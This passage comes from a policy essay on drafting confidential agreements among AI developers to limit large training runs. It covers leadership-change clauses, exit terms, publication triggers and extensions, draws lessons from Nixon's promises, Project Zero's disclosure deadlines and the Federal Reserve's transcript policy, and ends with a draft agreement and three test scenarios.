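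Senators asked for Nixon's letters to Thieu. A draft reply for Ford, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nixon*, refused the request and said that the administration had never treated the letters as an agreement "binding upon the Congress". This was probably legally correct, but Thieu had needed a promise that Congress would pay for.

It is also unclear whether Nixon meant to keep his word. A History News Network article argues that by 1972 he was trying to persuade Moscow and Beijing that he would accept a "decent interval" between the American withdrawal and a possible communist victory. If Congress had seen the letters in January 1973, it might well have rejected them. Thieu would then at least have known how far he could rely on them before he accepted the agreement.

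#### The understanding with Israel

Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, discussed Israel's nuclear programme on 26 September 1969, between the American challenge and Rabin's formal answers. No written record of the meeting is available. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test a nuclear weapon, declare one or make the programme visible, and that the White House stopped pressing Israel in return. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger had written that summer that public knowledge was "almost as dangerous as possession itself".

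The secrecy confused the American government. The White House ended the annual visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying to schedule a visit in June 1970. Other officials asked for the minutes of the meeting so they could follow the president's policy, and Kissinger noted that he had never seen them.

The understanding outlasted Nixon. In 1975, under Ford, the State Department refused to tell Congress it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced of it. In 2018 Adam Entous reported in The New Yorker that Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama and Trump had each signed a letter that Israeli officials understood as a promise not to press Israel to give up its nuclear weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *Nixon papers show US alarm over Israel's nuclear program* notes that Israel officially neither confirms nor denies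 having nuclear weapons.

#### Why one promise lasted

Nixon's promise to Thieu of a military response depended on money from Congress and public support for returning to an unpopular war. The understanding with Israel mostly required American officials to avoid discussing a subject. A president could do that alone, and a successor who knew little about the understanding could keep it by doing nothing.

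The two governments also continued to benefit. Israel kept its nuclear programme without American pressure, and the United States avoided an openly nuclear Israel, which might have pushed Arab states to seek their own weapons. Each could punish the other by ending its silence. Thieu had no comparable power over Washington, and the United States needed less from him once American troops and prisoners had come home. Israel's government also survived and asked each new president to renew the agreement.

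These two cases suggest what to ask about an AI promise, though they can't establish a general rule. A promise not to start a training run, like the promise to Israel, requires inaction, but it may become harder to keep every month. In the two-state variant, a president would also need legal power over private developers. If that power depended on a new law, the promise would share the main weakness of Nixon's letters to Thieu. The other state should therefore ask which parts of the promise the president can carry out without Congress.

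### Clauses for a change of leadership

#### Brief successors

When an American president leaves office, most White House records go to the National Archives, so new staff may not find a secret agreement in the remaining files. Companies can change leaders even faster. OpenAI changed its chief executive three times in five days in November 2023. The agreement should say: "Within 14 days of taking office, a new leader must read the full text and tell the custodians in writing whether the party will continue to honor the agreement." The person responsible for briefing the new leader should not be a political appointee or a close ally of the old one.

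#### Bind the institution

Nixon made his promises to Thieu in his own name, writing of "my intention" and "my absolute assurance". A company should sign through its board, which can still enforce the promise after the chief executive leaves. If B sells its AI division or moves its chips to a subsidiary, the buyer or subsidiary should have to accept the limit first. A government should sign in the name of the state and instruct the agencies that will carry out the agreement, so that none of them approves a forbidden training run by mistake.

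#### Renew often

Public pledges can also become uncertain when leaders change. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the voluntary AI commitments they had made under President Biden. Its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly said they would. A, B and C could confirm their agreement every three months and whenever a leader changes. If a company doesn't answer, the limit should continue so that the company can't escape it by staying silent, and the auditor should ask why. Governments with a longer agreement could schedule a renewal soon after each election.

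#### Define exit

Without a lawful way to leave, a new leader who dislikes the agreement may break it in secret. New START allowed either side to withdraw on three months' notice. For a 12-month limit on training, 30 days would probably be enough, and the clause could read: "A party may leave by giving the others and the auditor 30 days' notice. The limit and inspections continue during that period, and the others may leave on the same day. A party that leaves must still keep the terms secret, preserve its records and allow publication on the agreed date."

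If B gave notice, A and C could start larger runs on the same day as B, so B would gain little from leaving first. B could still prepare data and software during the notice period, but so could A and C. Without the last sentence of the clause, B could leave in month 23 to avoid the publication of a breach in month 24.

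## Writing the conditions for publication

An exit clause can require a departing party to allow publication on the agreed date, but only if the agreement sets one. Drafters can tie publication to a fixed date, an event anyone can observe, a custodian's finding or one party's request, or they can provide for release in stages. Most agreements need a fixed date as the default, with a few triggers for earlier release, because events, findings and requests depend on someone noticing or deciding something, which may never happen.

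### A fixed date

If an agreement sets a publication date, any party that wants to keep it secret for longer has to ask. The UKUSA agreement of 1946 had no known publication date, and the public first read it 64 years later. Keeping it secret required no decision, so neither Britain nor the United States had to justify another year of secrecy.

A date can hold even when the affected company objects. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, reports each flaw to the software's maker and publishes the details after a set time. Project Zero (2019) explains that Google's researchers had previously let the makers choose the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team then gave makers 90 days, and from 2015 it offered some of them a 14-day extension. Its record from February 2015 to July 2025 was:

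| Result | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed during the 14-day extension | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

These are the team's own figures, and they don't show how quickly the makers would have fixed the same flaws without a deadline. The team does report that one maker responded 40 percent faster over seven years.

Google's Project Zero introduced the 14-day extension after publishing flaws in Apple and Microsoft products at the deadline, before the companies had fixed them, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). To get the extension, a company had to name a day within those 14 days when it would release the fix. Google extended deadlines further in 10 of 2,103 cases, and those 10 came from five episodes. The longest delay was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor chips,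 which stayed secret for 216 days.

In November 2026 the team abolished the 14-day extension. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the flaw is fixed, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that AI helps attackers find the same flaws sooner, so secrecy protects users less than it did. AI also helps the team find several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. The team often had to argue with a maker about whether a flaw was fixed, especially when it couldn't see the code, and these disputes were becoming "unmanageable". It will still record whether a flaw is fixed, but this no longer affects the publication date.

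Some people in the security industry think the new deadlines are too short. The researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software maintainers would "burn out and give up", as quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

Experts also disagree about whether more dangerous secrets should have different publication dates. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Silvanovich rejects such distinctions because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic will still negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

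A, B and C have one agreement to publish rather than thousands of flaws, so they can consider one request for an extension. But they should avoid a condition such as "when the risk has passed", which would cause the same arguments as "when the flaw is fixed". They might also all prefer not to publish, because the agreement contains their own promise. Project Zero doesn't have this problem, because it already holds the details and is publishing somebody else's mistake.

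### How expected publication changes what people say

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, publishes its records on a routine timetable. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, a statement comes out after each meeting, minutes follow three weeks later, and the full transcript appears after about five years. Because the committee releases a whole year's transcripts together, some stay confidential for six years. The Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* attributes part of this delay to the lack of a set release date. Still, every year's transcripts come out eventually, so a release doesn't suggest that anyone has won or lost an argument about secrecy.

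The committee adopted this system under pressure. Until May 1976 it kept detailed accounts of its discussions and published them about five years later. It then stopped producing these accounts, but staff kept raw transcripts of later meetings to help them write the minutes. In 1993 Representative Henry Gonzalez of Texas demanded the transcripts. The Texas Observer (1994) quotes William McDonough, then president of the New York Fed, telling colleagues that "we could destroy the material". The committee instead offered to publish edited transcripts after five years, which Gonzalez called unacceptable.

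Alan Greenspan, the committee's chair, told Congress that publishing transcripts would make the meetings "nearly unproductive" because members would no longer speak frankly. Members who spoke before 1993 had generally not expected anyone to publish their words, so researchers could compare the meetings before and after the change. The evidence partly supports him:

- Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether members became more reluctant to disagree. They compared the three years before the change with the three years after it, and their results supported Greenspan's concern.
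- Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse what members talked about. They compared newer members, who had more reputation to build, with experienced ones. They found that members prepared more carefully but also conformed more, and that the better preparation had the larger effect.
- LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) argues that the quality of discussion didn't suffer.

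Members changed their behaviour even though publication was five years away, so a 24-month delay would probably affect the auditor and panel in the worked example at least as much. They might write more careful reasons, but they might also settle difficult questions by telephone before the meeting. A, B and C should therefore publish the panel's votes and reasons, not a transcript of its discussion. The custodians should receive each record as soon as it is written, so nobody can later follow McDonough's suggestion.

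### Release in stages

Staged release gives outsiders something to check while the sensitive details stay confidential. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker, naming the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) describes this as an alert, "not a blueprint for attackers". *Reporting Transparency*, the team's public list, shows for example that Project Zero reported a flaw in Apple's macOS on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027, so anyone can ask why if the details don't appear in January.

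Staged publication can fail if the first release lets readers work out the rest. In 2021 Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a flaw was fixed before publishing its details, to give users time to install the fix (Willis 2021). Attackers can now study a fix and work out the flaw almost immediately, which is one reason the team dropped the wait. Similarly, if A, B and C announced that B had exceeded their ceiling by 20 percent, anyone who could estimate the size of B's run could calculate the ceiling. A drafter should test each stage by showing it to someone who hasn't seen the agreement and asking them to guess the rest.

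The parties may also publish the harmless first stage and then stop. To prevent this, each stage needs its own date, and the first release should list what is still to come.

### Observable events

If publication depends on an event that anyone can check, nobody has to exercise judgement. Google has adopted a rule of this kind for outside researchers who report flaws in its own products. Google's *Expanding Transparency* states that it will automatically publish a report submitted since 1 December 2026 if it meets these conditions:

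- Google paid the researcher at least $10,000.
- At least 30 days have passed since Google fixed the flaw, and at least seven since it told the researcher about the reward.
- The report wasn't part of a special event or grant that might involve unreleased products.

The researcher can ask Google to remove sensitive details first. These conditions are easy to check, but they measure importance only roughly. For example, an instructive report that earned $9,000 doesn't qualify. In an AI agreement, a condition based on computation can be hard to check, because companies don't always publish how much they used. The remedy in both cases is to set a fixed publication date that applies if the event never occurs or nobody sees it.

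### Findings by a custodian

Only someone with access to confidential evidence can decide whether a company has secretly broken a limit. A custodian or panel can do this, but it may hesitate because it can't undo a mistaken publication and few people would blame it for waiting. It may also be reluctant to offend the companies that pay it. The agreement should give it a deadline and require it to announce publicly if it misses it, without naming the accused. The companies should deposit its fees for the whole period on the day they sign.

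### Requests by one party

Letting any party demand publication protects a party that has kept its promise when the others prefer silence. But a party could also time its demand to hurt a rival, for example in the week before the rival sells shares. A safer rule would let any party request publication but require an outsider to confirm that the request meets a condition in the agreement.

Another option is to wait until several people independently report the same thing. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed this in their 2012 article on information escrows for problems such as sexual harassment, where the first person to complain often risks disbelief and retaliation. Under their proposal, a victim gives a complaint to a trusted third party, who forwards it only if enough other people complain about the same person. Victims may be more willing to come forward if they know they won't be alone.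 Callisto, a nonprofit, later built a matching system for sexual assault reports at American colleges.

An auditor could hold employees' reports of suspicious training runs in the same way. Suppose 30 employees at B can file reports, and each has a 2 percent chance of filing a mistaken one during the year. Suppose also that if B breaks the limit, ten of them will notice, and each of those ten has a 20 percent chance of reporting it.

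| Matching reports needed | Chance that mistakes alone start an inquiry | Chance that employees expose a real breach |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45% | 89% |
| Two | 12% | 62% |
| Three | 2% | 32% |

Requiring two reports would prevent most false alarms but also miss many breaches. Employees might be more willing to report if they knew the auditor would wait for a second person. If this raised each employee's chance of reporting from 20 to 30 percent, the two-report rule would expose 85 percent of breaches. The calculation assumes that employees act independently, but two friends on the same team may not.

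The matching system should be optional. An employee who sees an urgent danger or a violation of the law must be able to report it at once, as the reporting clause proposed earlier guarantees.

### Defining a trigger event

A clause that makes publication due "if a party breaks this agreement" leaves the parties to argue about what counts as a breach, who decides and when. A better version would be: "Publication is due if at least two of the three panel members find that a party started a training run above the ceiling during the 12-month limit."

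The agreement still has to say how anyone can prove a breach. If the panel had to wait until a run on the chips assumed earlier passed the ceiling, the breach would be almost four months old. Engineers usually decide how long a run will be before they start it, because the length determines how they adjust the model during training. The definition should therefore cover any run planned to exceed the ceiling, as well as any run that has passed it.

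A trigger should also survive three kinds of manipulation:

- **Faking.** A might plant a false document to make B look guilty. The panel should need two kinds of evidence from different sources, such as a training plan and the chips' logs.
- **Hiding.** B might persuade the auditor to keep quiet. The auditor should send the custodians a signed statement every month, and a missing statement should start an inquiry.
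- **Provoking.** Someone might cause the event in order to open the text. A party shouldn't be able to rely on an event that it caused, and an outsider's attack shouldn't release anything automatically.

### Testing four triggers

| Event | How someone could fake it | How someone could hide it | How someone could provoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proven breach | A party invents evidence against a rival | The cheater splits one run into several smaller ones | A party spreads a false rumour that it is about to break the limit |
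| A serious incident | A party exaggerates a minor failure | The developer calls it a routine fault | An outsider attacks a party's model |
| A non-party crossing the threshold | D overstates the size of its run | D publishes nothing about it | A party rents D the chips it needs |
| A party's withdrawal | Hardly possible if the notice needs the board's signature | The party stops complying without giving notice | Rivals make staying in the agreement unpleasant |

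#### A proven breach

This is the strongest of the four triggers because it deters cheating while the limit is still in force. Publishing the ceiling in the middle of the 12 months helps D, but the number is less useful by then. The suspension clause proposed earlier lets the other companies train up to the size of the cheater's run, so the old ceiling no longer shows how large their runs will be. The panel should publish the finding, the cheater's name and the old ceiling, and withhold the size of the forbidden run until month 24.

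#### A serious incident

The word "serious" is too vague to define when publication is required. The parties could instead tie publication to an existing legal duty, such as California's requirement that frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that concealed such an incident would then be breaking the law as well as the agreement.

However, many incidents are unrelated to the size of a training run. If someone stole a model from A, publishing the ceiling wouldn't help the victims, and a detailed account of the theft might help other thieves. The trigger should require the panel to decide promptly whether publication would help outsiders protect themselves. It would help, for example, if an incident showed that models below the ceiling can already cause great harm, because governments would need to know that when they set their own limits.

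#### A non-party crossing the threshold

If D trained a model above the ceiling, A, B and C would want to reconsider their limit. That would justify a meeting but not publication, which would tell D exactly how far ahead it was. If publication were automatic, D could even use announcements to search for the ceiling. If D announced a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP and nothing happened, then announced one of 1.2 × 10^27 and the text came out, it would know that the ceiling lay between the two.

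Outside estimates of the computation used in training can also be far off, so any party should be able to call a meeting over D's run, but the parties shouldn't have to publish because of it.

#### A party's withdrawal

A signed notice of withdrawal is easy to verify, but full publication would punish a company for leaving lawfully, so B might stay in the agreement and cheat instead. Full publication would also expose the limit that A and C still intended to keep. The auditor should announce that B has left and when its notice period ended, because customers may have relied on B's name, but should disclose nothing else. If all three companies leave, no limit remains to protect, and full publication should follow within 30 days.

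### Who may delay publication

Even a well-chosen publication date can fall at a bad time. A compliance report might describe a data-centre weakness that engineers haven't yet repaired. In the two-state variant, announcing a breach during a military crisis could worsen it.

Someone needs the power to delay publication, but it should not be a party with something to hide. Under the veto in the START I annex, for example, an objection meant to be temporary could keep information secret permanently. The parties to an agreement between two governments will often insist on such a veto. A drafter who can't avoid it should at least make each objection expire after 90 days unless a minister renews it in public.

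For A, B and C, the panel should decide. It could delay the month-24 publication once, by up to 90 days, and publication after a breach once, by up to 14 days. The party asking for more time should have to say what it will do and on which day it will finish, as under Project Zero's old extension. Embarrassment, lawsuits and falling share prices shouldn't count as reasons for delay.

To allow for the extension, the companies should set the timed copy described earlier to open at month 27 instead of month 24. If all three companies withheld their key shares in month 24, they could then gain three months of secrecy without permission, but everyone would see that they had missed the date.

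### A draft for A, B and C

This draft assumes that the companies have obtained the legal protection they need. It leaves out the earlier clauses on inspections, leaks and changes of leadership.

1. **First day.** "When we sign, we will publish our names, the auditor's name, the subject of this agreement, the publication date, a general description of the triggers, the encrypted text and its signed hash. We will also publish our promise to notify the auditor before starting any training run above 10^26 FLOP."
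2. **Custodians.** "The notary and the archive will each hold one of the five key shares. The ceiling will have its own key, divided in the same way, so that opening it does not open the other clauses. The auditor and the panel will send the custodians a copy of every challenge, answer, inspection report and decision within two days. Nobody may change or destroy these records before publication."
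3. **Default date.** "Every key holder must release its share 24 months after signing. No party's consent is needed. All the parties together may choose an earlier date."
4. **Breach.** "If the panel finds that a party started a run above the ceiling, the panel will publish its finding and the party's name within seven days. The key holders will release the ceiling at the same time."
5. **Incident.** "A party that must report a critical safety incident to a public authority must tell the panel on the same day. The panel will decide within 14 days whether publishing any part of this agreement would help others to protect themselves. If so, the key holders must release that part."
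6. **Withdrawal.** "If a party leaves, the auditor will announce this when the notice period ends. The terms will stay sealed until the default date. If every party leaves, the key holders will publish the text within 30 days."
7. **Extension.** "The panel may delay publication under clause 3 once, by up to 90 days, or under clause 4 once, by up to 14 days. It must find that publication would put people or computer systems in specific danger, and that the danger will probably end within that time. It must announce the delay and the general reason on the same day."
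8. **Redactions.** "The panel may remove the locations and security details of data centres, the design of models, and information that would identify an employee who made a report. It must mark each gap and state the reason. It may not remove the ceiling, the dates, its findings or its votes."
9. **Compliance record.** "The panel will publish with the text, for each party, the number of inspections, any inspection the party refused, the size of its largest training run to the nearest power of ten, and every challenge with its answer and result."

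Under clause 4, the panel publishes its own finding because A and C might prefer to hide a breach by B. The panel doesn't need a key to do this. Clause 8 has a precedent in the Federal Reserve's Open Market Committee, which removes only a very small amount of confidential information about people, businesses and foreign officials from its transcripts and leaves visible gaps where it does.

### Three test runs

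#### Full compliance

A, B and C keep to the limit, which ends in month 12. In month 13 they could publish early under clause 3, since D can no longer use the number against them. Suppose C refuses because it hopes to negotiate a second limit and doesn't want to reveal its starting point. The text then stays sealed until month 24, when the key holders release it and journalists check it against the hash.

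The record contains no proven breach, but a company could have cheated without being caught. If a given company had a 10 percent chance of cheating, and the combined checks would catch 87.5 percent of breaches, a clean record leaves about a 1.4 percent chance that it cheated.

#### A breach in month 7

On the first day of month 7, B starts a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP without notifying the auditor. A challenges B on day 10 because of unusual electricity use. B answers on day 15, the auditor inspects by day 25, and the panel decides by day 35. With 100,000 chips, B has completed about 15 percent of the run and is still far below the ceiling. The panel finds a breach anyway because the training plan and the logs both show a run twice the permitted size.

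By day 42 the public knows that B broke the limit and that the ceiling was 10^27 FLOP. A and C may now start runs of up to 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but D doesn't know that number. More than four months of the original limit remain, and B's run needs more than six months to finish, so customers and regulators can still press B to stop, though the draft gives nobody the authority to force it to. In month 24 the rest of the text comes out, along with the power of ten closest to the size of B's run.

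The test shows a gap in clause 9. Rounding protects an honest company's research plans, but in B's case it would keep readers from telling a small overshoot from a large one. The drafter should add: "If the panel has found a breach, it must publish the exact size of the forbidden run."

#### A disputed accusation in month 10

At the end of month 10, C accuses B of hiding a run. B has 300,000 chips, and its logs cover 85 percent of their time so far. The other 15 percent is about 329 million chip-hours, more than the roughly 278 million needed for a run at the ceiling. B says it spent that time repairing chips and serving customers whose records it deletes for privacy. The auditor finds no training plan for a forbidden run, and interviews with engineers are inconclusive.

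One panel member votes to find a breach and two vote that nobody has proved one. The panel publishes nothing, because otherwise C could damage B just by accusing it. The panel keeps the case open and sends the auditor back a month later, when better records cover all but 6 percent of the disputed period. That leaves about 131 million chip-hours unaccounted for, less than half of what a forbidden run would need, so the panel closes the case.

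In month 23, B asks for an extension because it is about to sell shares and investors will read about the accusation. The panel refuses, since clause 7 covers only danger to people and computer systems. The text comes out in month 24 with C's accusation, B's answer and both of the panel's decisions.
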